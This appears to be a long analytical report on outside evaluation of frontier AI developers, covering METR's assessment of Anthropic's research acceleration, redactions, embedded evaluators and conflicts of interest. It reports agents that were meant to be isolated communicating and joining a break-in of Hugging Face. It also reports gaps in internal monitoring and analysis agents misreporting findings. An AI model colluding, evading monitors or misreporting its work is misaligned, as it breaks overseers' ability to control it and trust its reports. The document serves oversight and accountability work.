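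METR lists the claims it dropped among the effects of its need to stay on good terms with the companies. This is worrying because a good editor cuts a claim for being weak, whether or not it flatters a company. METR stands by its conclusions, and few evaluators have been this candid about their own compromises. No contract gave the companies control over which claims METR dropped, so better contract terms alone would not have changed those decisions.

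### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speedup was due to AI. No test of a model can answer this question. Anthropic uses its own models to help build their successors. If this makes its research much faster, each model could arrive sooner than the last, leaving less and less time to check them.

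According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

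*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR got better access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models. The records included the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so METR could place models the company never released on the same timeline as those it sold, which nobody can do from launch announcements.

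METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers "well-specified" tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR called the figure highly uncertain, and its team did not entirely agree on it.

The main public evidence comes from an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI designed the original, and Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025, using several methods.

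| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the main result. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also varied its assumption about the distribution of task difficulty, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At the low end, 1.1, Anthropic would hardly have sped up at all. METR suggested that the figure might be lower with all developers included because Anthropic understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because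 it tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

If the main figure is right, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two at its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, that means Anthropic would have sped up by only about 20% without AI, instead of doubling its pace. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

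Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to treat this as very loose evidence, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

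### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. It let METR state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better Anthropic's methods are getting), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

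The redactions hurt some conclusions more than others. On the speed of progress, the public now has more information than before, including AECI scores for models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) points out that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. The scores for internal models make that much harder to believe.

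*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026), reports that METR's researchers found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding back Anthropic's progress. This may be the most important finding in METR's assessment, because it suggests that the acceleration could continue. But Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, as Mowshowitz complains, so readers cannot see which bottlenecks METR considered or why it dismissed them.

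Anthropic also used something like a right of withdrawal, though only for part of the work. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR was able to disclose this, so readers at least know that nobody outside has verified the split. Under the terms of the *Frontier Risk Report*, a company could have withdrawn entirely without readers knowing it had taken part.

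### The case for secrecy, and the reply

In October, three weeks before METR's assessment came out, Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It proposes instead to show the evidence to outside evaluators, who would then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

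Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, made the same argument on X and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The redactions do not seem to have been made because of the danger from malicious actors, which is a good reason to hide, for example, how to get round a model's safeguards.

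The argument for these redactions has merit, because anyone who worries that AI research is speeding up should not want Anthropic to publish instructions for speeding it up further. Evaluators who refused to keep such secrets would also lose access, and without access METR could not have produced the assessment. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the assessment.

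But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published. A passage that would speed up a rival's research would usually also cost Anthropic money. Readers can't tell which consideration decided the borderline cases, and Anthropic could remove any passage without METR's agreement.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had made a more basic objection in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that society cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. She considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute.

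Investors accept an accountant's signature without seeing the company's books because accountants broadly agree on how to check them. There is no similar agreement on how to measure the acceleration of AI research. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust both METR's honesty and its interpretation of evidence that other competent people, who never saw it, might have interpreted differently.

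Anthropic's plan for evaluators to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" only partly worked. The public got the conclusions and some of the reasoning, but most of the important evidence stayed inside the company. According to Brinsa, METR thought this left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Saying whether the redactions mattered

As a compromise, METR kept Anthropic's secrets in the acceleration assessment but had a contractual right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. Without such a right, a company could in principle hide the fact that it had made redactions.

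Readers can learn from such a statement that METR had stronger, or at least more informative, reasons for estimating a doubling than the AECI figures, but could not publish them. Without the statement, readers might have assumed that the AECI figures were the main reason. Regulators and journalists can also use the table of missing topics as a list of things to ask Anthropic about.

METR's statements about redactions have varied a good deal, and some are easy to misread. The most reassuring kind is that the company removed nothing, but that can be because the evidence was never in the document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made this statement in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a review that Anthropic could have vetoed outright. They based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report, so their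 statement could not cover anything the company had left out of that version. METR also had no specific redactions to comment on in its review of Anthropic's February report. But Anthropic only summarised the internal tests and staff survey behind that report, and METR did not review whether the company was right to leave out the details.

The *Frontier Risk Report* states that, except where METR noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This assurance is useful if the reader agrees with METR about what is important. A reader more interested in one company's behavior than in the industry's overall risk might have cared about some of the details that METR let the companies redact.

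An evaluator can also judge whether a redaction was justified. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed the redactions in a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models. METR found that the reasons Anthropic had given publicly justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. For the later acceleration assessment, METR passed on Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, so its approval of the earlier redactions does not extend to the later ones.

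Even with a full and honest statement, readers cannot tell whether the hidden evidence is strong, whether a different expert would draw the same conclusion from it, or whether the company showed the evaluator everything relevant. Some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted. METR also acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

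The statement is most useful when it states that nothing important is missing, because readers can then judge the argument from the published text. When most of the best evidence is missing, as in November, the statement is an honest warning but doesn't help readers check the conclusion.

### Parliament asks to see the rest

One way to reduce this dependence on METR is to show the evidence to someone else who can keep it confidential. Mowshowitz suggested that the US Congress should want to see the full assessment, and endorsed the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

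A committee of the British House of Commons has asked Anthropic for the unredacted text, in a letter from its chair, Liam Byrne, dated 27 November. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused a week later. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but that the omitted information is highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

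Byrne (2026) answered the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He accepted there was a case for not publishing sensitive material, but argued that this did not rule out showing it privately to a committee whose job is to scrutinise AI. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

That last charge is a little harsh, since Anthropic's worry about speeding up rivals is partly about safety. Byrne has the better argument on the main point. A parliamentary committee does not build AI models, so the company's stated reason applies only if someone leaks the document. That could happen, but METR's staff could leak it too, and Anthropic accepted that risk. The committee would probably need expert help to use what it read, since even METR's own team did not fully agree on what the data meant after eleven weeks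 with it.

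## Evaluators who work inside the company

A company that refuses to publish its evidence can still let an outsider examine it. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator with employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually on its premises. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees.

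"Employee-like" access is vague, because a receptionist and a head of security are both employees but have different access. Charnock and colleagues are more precise in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper written mostly at GovAI, an AI policy research centre. They want evaluators to have the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended.

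### What remote testers can't see

Remote testers learn how a model answers, but very little about how its developer uses it internally or would detect misbehavior. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors that read agents' chains of thought did not run on the cybersecurity tests during which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. An outsider with only the percentage would have found it reassuring, while someone with access to the monitoring system could have asked which activities it left out.

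Evaluators on the premises can examine the company's live internal systems and ask the people who run them about anything odd. The company could instead build a copy of those systems for remote testers, but the testers would have trouble checking that the copy was accurate, and it would go out of date whenever the company changed the original.

Deep access may also be safer on the company's premises. Remote testers need credentials that work over the internet, which attackers can steal. A company that hosts its evaluators can give them its own computers instead, which partly addresses the security objection to showing outsiders a model's internals.

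Having evaluators on site creates other risks for the company, because they may overhear conversations or see projects unrelated to their review. Employees may also tell them about worries they have not raised with management. For the public, such disclosures are one of the best reasons to have evaluators on site, though a company might see them as a drawback.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The researcher found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one METR thought would be very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

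So the method can work, but one person examined only part of one company's monitoring, and the company has probably changed that system since.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at its offices for two days. It then asked them back twice, for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

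OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Both sides agreed to leave out how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did and what reasons they gave, but could not judge whether OpenAI had been careless.

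The investigators also could not question the model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted this model and that its own researchers could not use it either, so equal access did not help. The investigators had to request data from OpenAI's infrastructure because they could not look at it directly.

OpenAI was fairly generous when the investigators asked for information. Nine of its researchers talked to them in some depth. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR objected that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a much larger one for the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators substantially expanded and revised their report after each return visit, and it would have been worse if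 they had stopped after the two days originally planned.

The evaluators checked whether the larger set was complete. They took a random sample of 100 messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had pieces missing, so they could see only a bit over 90% of the activity. This is a good way to test whether a company has handed over everything, but it depends on the collection of messages being sound, and OpenAI supplied that too.

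OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to the company's comments.

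OpenAI wrote in its own technical report that the outside assessment had informed its analysis. METR did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the investigation's scope. METR's work with OpenAI on the incident therefore does not mean that METR confirmed OpenAI's account.

### The September pledges

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods and finished models. He said Anthropic was committing to this without waiting for the others. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the passage in full and then attacks it.

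Other company heads followed, with varying firmness. According to Charnock and colleagues, Sam Altman committed OpenAI to giving evaluators employee-like access, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also cites a post by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

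Six companies signed the nonbinding White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same month. According to Anthropic, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is weaker than Altman's pledge, because a company could keep it by hiring an auditor without giving them employee-level access to anything. OpenAI's November pilot, however, seemed to fall short of Altman's pledge.

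On 18 September, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would evaluate its models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture, although it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It also admitted that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

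### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-member METR team employee-like access. Anthropic supplies the team's computers and a place to work. The team can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team can, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

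Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and that Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The veto was a real concession. Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's misalignment review five days after the announcement, but the older terms, including the veto, still applied because they had started work before the change. The date of a METR report therefore doesn't reliably show which terms applied, so readers need to check the statement at the top.

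Two weeks later METR published another review, this time with much deeper access, titled *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but they thought those models might plausibly have crossed their early warning threshold already. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, but METR could still publish a conclusion that was awkward for the company.

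### Seven questions to settle beforehand

"Embedded" describes where evaluators work and roughly what they can see, but leaves much else unspecified. Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that a company and its evaluators should settle before they begin.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, whether models are aligned | At least all three |
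| How do they gather information? | Using systems, talking to staff, reading documents | All three, with the same access as internal risk staff |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments happen? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after an event, or unannounced | All the time, with special investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
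| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually government in the worst cases |

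Continuous work is the most demanding of these recommendations. It is needed because companies keep changing their models and the systems that monitor them, so a finding from March may be wrong by June. A company that can't yet manage continuous work should hold periodic reviews with no fixed end date, which Charnock and colleagues regard as a stopgap.

Under this proposal, evaluators would get any additional information they request without having to justify the request, unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them. Evaluators would keep editorial control over their reports. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not findings just because they look bad, and evaluators would state whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions. The developer would then publish a plan saying which recommendations it accepts, and report on its progress.

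The paper names OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as bodies to which evaluators could take serious or unresolved concerns. This is better than relying on the manager whose team has the problem, but both bodies are part of the companies' own governance. If one of them decided to do nothing, the evaluators would need a government willing to listen, and Charnock and colleagues mostly leave that route for later.

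Companies also have a legal reason to hesitate before letting evaluators in, because an evaluator's notes may end up in court. A federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that lets evaluators in takes on a risk that its rivals can avoid by keeping them out. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on procedures for handling legal demands for these records. That would help a little, but the unfairness would disappear only if every company had to take part.

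### Five conditions from the evaluators' side

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on 18 September, the day of the Accenture announcement. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, along with many people who run or work for evaluation organisations. They set five minimum conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent. No frontier company may own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
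- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and to speak to the company's board without a filter.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
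- Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The condition on disagreement is the most unusual and would be easy to meet. METR's team did not entirely agree on how much faster Anthropic's research had become, and readers learned something from the disagreement.

The condition on publication allows redactions, through a time-limited process, to protect "critical interests in intellectual property", privacy, security, customers' information and public safety. Much of what Anthropic removed in November would probably count as intellectual property, so a company could meet the condition and still remove most of the best evidence.

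The letter gives AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations, as an example of how to codify such conditions, and cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report* as a case of early adoption. But that exercise allowed silent exits and unmarked redactions, so adopting the standard did not secure the openness the letter calls for.

### Are they like bank supervisors?

Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Evaluators and bank supervisors do similar daily work. According to Charnock and colleagues, when the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must provide a lockable office and individual workstations, and the inspectors get read-only access to the relevant systems. The inspectors work to a scope and timetable fixed beforehand. METR's investigators at OpenAI also had a place to work, internal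 records and staff to interview.

The resemblance mostly ends there, because the law gives bank supervisors their access. American examiners of national banks may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank can complain about its supervisor but cannot make the supervisor leave. METR, by contrast, got the additional transcripts it requested because OpenAI was willing to provide them.

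Gyges objects, based on this difference, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the company, and concludes that presenting it as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic gave up its veto over what the evaluators publish a month later, which a company trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to do.

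The point about authority is right, though, and it matters because Amodei called the evaluators the key step in making it possible to verify promises to slow AI development. An evaluator whom the company can dismiss is useful as long as the company intends to keep its promise and wants others to believe it. If the company decided to break the promise, it could end the arrangement first. The evaluators' departure would warn the public, but only if they were free to disclose it. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would be much closer to bank supervisors, since a company could not dismiss them.

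Embedded evaluators have one advantage over bank supervisors, who generally keep examination results confidential. METR can't order Anthropic to change anything, but it can tell the public what it concluded. Publicity is its main source of power, so redactions weaken it more than they would weaken a supervisor who could issue orders.

### Working too closely

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months may come to like them, see problems as they do, and avoid embarrassing them. Less personal concerns can affect their judgement even during a short stay. METR wrote that during its six days at OpenAI, it knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It said this affected its judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its substantive claims.

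An evaluator who reasons this way will tend to be gentlest after the worst incidents, when a frank account could do the company the most harm.

Working closely with staff also makes evaluators useful, so keeping them at a distance would not solve the problem. An engineer is more likely to mention a worrying shortcut to someone they know than to a stranger. The proposed safeguards are meant to preserve this contact while limiting its harmful effects. If several organisations work at the same company, a lenient one risks being contradicted by the others. Reporting directly to the board lets evaluators bypass the people they work with every day, and secure funding makes it less risky to offend the company.

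Employment rules could help as well. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from an institution they supervised. Charnock and colleagues cite this rule to support a waiting period before evaluators join a developer's competitors, which would protect trade secrets. Protecting evaluators' independence would require a waiting period for jobs at the company they evaluated, as in the banking rule. This risk to independence has already come up in practice, when Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's November team.

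### Access is not evidence

After the September pledges, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised the question of how to make sure that outside evaluators' access to companies produces useful results. METR's work at OpenAI is a good example of the difficulty. The 1,300 transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. Suppose they averaged only two million tokens each, or about 1.5 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need

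1,300 × 1,500,000 ÷ (250 × 60 × 2,000) = 65 years

to get through them. The three investigators had six days.

They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. They also needed the company's help to run the analysis. OpenAI's safety filters interfered with it until the company provided a version of the model without them, and by the third visit OpenAI had raised the investigators' tokens-per-minute limit tenfold.

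One of the agents missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, so they could make deceptive behaviour seem more innocent than it was. A more serious problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have caught one.

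METR reported all this itself, and thinks that without AI nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available. It is less sure of its account of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. With more time, investigators could check more of the agents' work. This is another reason to have evaluators in place before something goes wrong, since they would already know the systems and would not have to start by finding out how the company had put its data together.

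Evaluators inside the company would still need good ways of testing what they find. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Cotra, who had been one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, wrote a month after the report came out that a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. An evaluator inside the company can look at that training, which a remote tester cannot, but would still have to work out what the model had learned from it.

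## Money, staff and dependence on the company

An evaluator can have good tests, deep access and the right to publish, and still have reasons to go easy on a developer. Independence of interest means that what an evaluator gains or loses from the developer doesn't depend on its findings. An evaluator paid a fixed fee that the developer can't withdraw may therefore be more independent than an unpaid one that will lose access if the developer dislikes its report.

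Four questions cover most of the ways an evaluator can depend on a developer:

- Who pays for the work, in money or in kind?
- Who can end the relationship?
- Where do the evaluator's staff come from, and where might they work next?
- Which of the developer's people are their friends, partners or former colleagues?

An evaluator can be independent of a company in some ways but not others. American taxpayers fund CAISI, so its budget doesn't come from the companies it tests. But developers can leave their voluntary agreements with it, and Collin Burns, who ran the center for four days in April, had worked at Anthropic. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that Elon Musk has suggested having American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. A Chinese laboratory would have few personal ties to an American one and wouldn't need its money, but it would gain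 a good deal if the review embarrassed its rival.

### Who pays for the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) matches every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. About 166 were external, or a little over two per card.

The same few outside evaluators appear in different developers' model cards, and sometimes a developer funds an evaluator that helps test its models. Most of the money comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders and recipients were matched at random.

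Company staff have months with a model and can run many more tests than outside evaluators, which makes the 68% figure less damning. A simple count also gives a quick benchmark the same weight as a three-week study. A bigger limitation is that developers write the system cards, so the mapping misses any outside test a company leaves out of its card. It also misses work published elsewhere, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

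The researchers could trace only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. Their method gives good evidence about who pays, but it can't detect job offers, friendships or an evaluator's fear of losing access.

Concentrated funding is a separate problem from funding by developers. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, lists on its *Support us* page about $34.6 million in grants since March 2025 from one donor, Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. That money doesn't come from a developer, but it leaves Epoch AI heavily dependent on one foundation, and Gyges points out that the foundation's main funders are investors in Anthropic.

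*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds the same pattern across the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity that helps donors choose where to give. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had names like "Cleaner Futures".

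The comparison explains why a stranger might distrust these bodies, but it is weaker evidence that their findings are biased. Bak-Coleman says the argument is about structure, not anyone's intentions. A donor with shares in Anthropic is several steps away from any test result and would have trouble rewarding a lenient one. Anthropic itself could end an evaluator's access at short notice, and that seems the more serious threat, although a map of funding wouldn't include it.

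### METR's money and METR's access

METR is a hard case because it has dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest but still has several others. In its account of its funding, METR names donors such as the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and pooled funds including Longview's. The UK AI Security Institute, itself an outside evaluator, has also given money. METR doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier companies, though the rule as stated in that account doesn't mention investors. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so an AI company it offended could not easily put it out of business.

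METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. Gyges objects that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, and that METR could in theory resell them for many millions of dollars, though Gyges is sure it never would. Tokens for testing the donor's own model aren't much of a favour, because nobody can test a model without using it. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, and those are closer to a gift. METR could presumably now afford to pay for some of them, which would weaken the objection at a modest cost.

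METR depends on developers mainly for access to unreleased models and a desk inside Anthropic, which only the developer can grant and money can't buy. METR has admitted that it left out some unflattering claims because it needed to stay on good terms with companies.

#### Gyges's case

Gyges thinks METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and first cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some staff from those companies. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to stand aside, and that the accountant's managers should have no such history with the client's managers either.

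Gyges also links METR's funding to Coefficient Giving. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, the foundation funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. The foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its tie to the foundation. But METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

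The argument about social ties is the strongest, since METR itself supplies the evidence and nobody disputes it. The argument about money is much weaker, because the funds pass through two organisations before they reach METR, and $10 million is small beside METR's other commitments.

Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small, and doubts that even a handful of them evaluate models. That was an exaggeration, since METR's website lists 25 technical staff, and six METR people began work at Anthropic a month after the article. Six people can't watch everything that thousands of employees do, but a small staff limits how much METR can find and has little to do with whether it wants to find it.

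METR has denied acting as an auditor, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement, describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. Friendships with company staff matter less in a research group that shares what it learns than in an auditor whose signature other people rely on. However, Gyges was mainly attacking the comparison between METR and bank supervisors, and METR's ties do weaken that comparison. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. METR should do so, because the review would cost it little and replace much of the speculation on both sides.

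#### Would a reasonable person trust it less?

METR's conflict-of-interest policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, requires METR to write down the full details of any potential conflict of interest among the staff working on a risk assessment. METR must then ask whether a reasonable person with no link to METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading those details.

The test is sensible, but METR applies it to itself and has to guess what the reasonable person would think. It also concerns the staff on one assessment, while Bak-Coleman's complaint is about the whole network of donors, charities and former employees, which might never come up in a review of one team's conflicts.

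The policy seems to work better for individuals, as when METR disclosed that a member of the acceleration team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. On its careers page, METR also offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which should make its staff less eager to leave. But as a nonprofit, METR can't offer them shares, while Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public.

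AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, might not have caught the job discussion. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman finds that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. It also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and it cannot prevent the hope of future access from influencing a report.

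Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with two rag dolls, Raggedy Ann and Raggedy Andy, who start an AI company with their father's money. Andy gives his shares to his sister and leaves to found an evaluator, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. The story is a caricature, but milder versions of several of its parts exist in the field. The forum could easily close some of the gaps, for example by requiring evaluators to disclose job offers. Disclosure rules can't do much about the influence of future access, because every evaluator hopes to be invited back.

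### Ties to effective altruism

Some White House officials and AI executives think existing safety groups are too close to the leading AI companies, Curi reported for Axios. Critics have also pointed to ties between people at METR and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophe. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

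METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. This is a good answer to the charge that an investigator was married to a board member while judging the company, but it leaves open when talks about the seat began. A disclosure rule for spouses could cover such talks.

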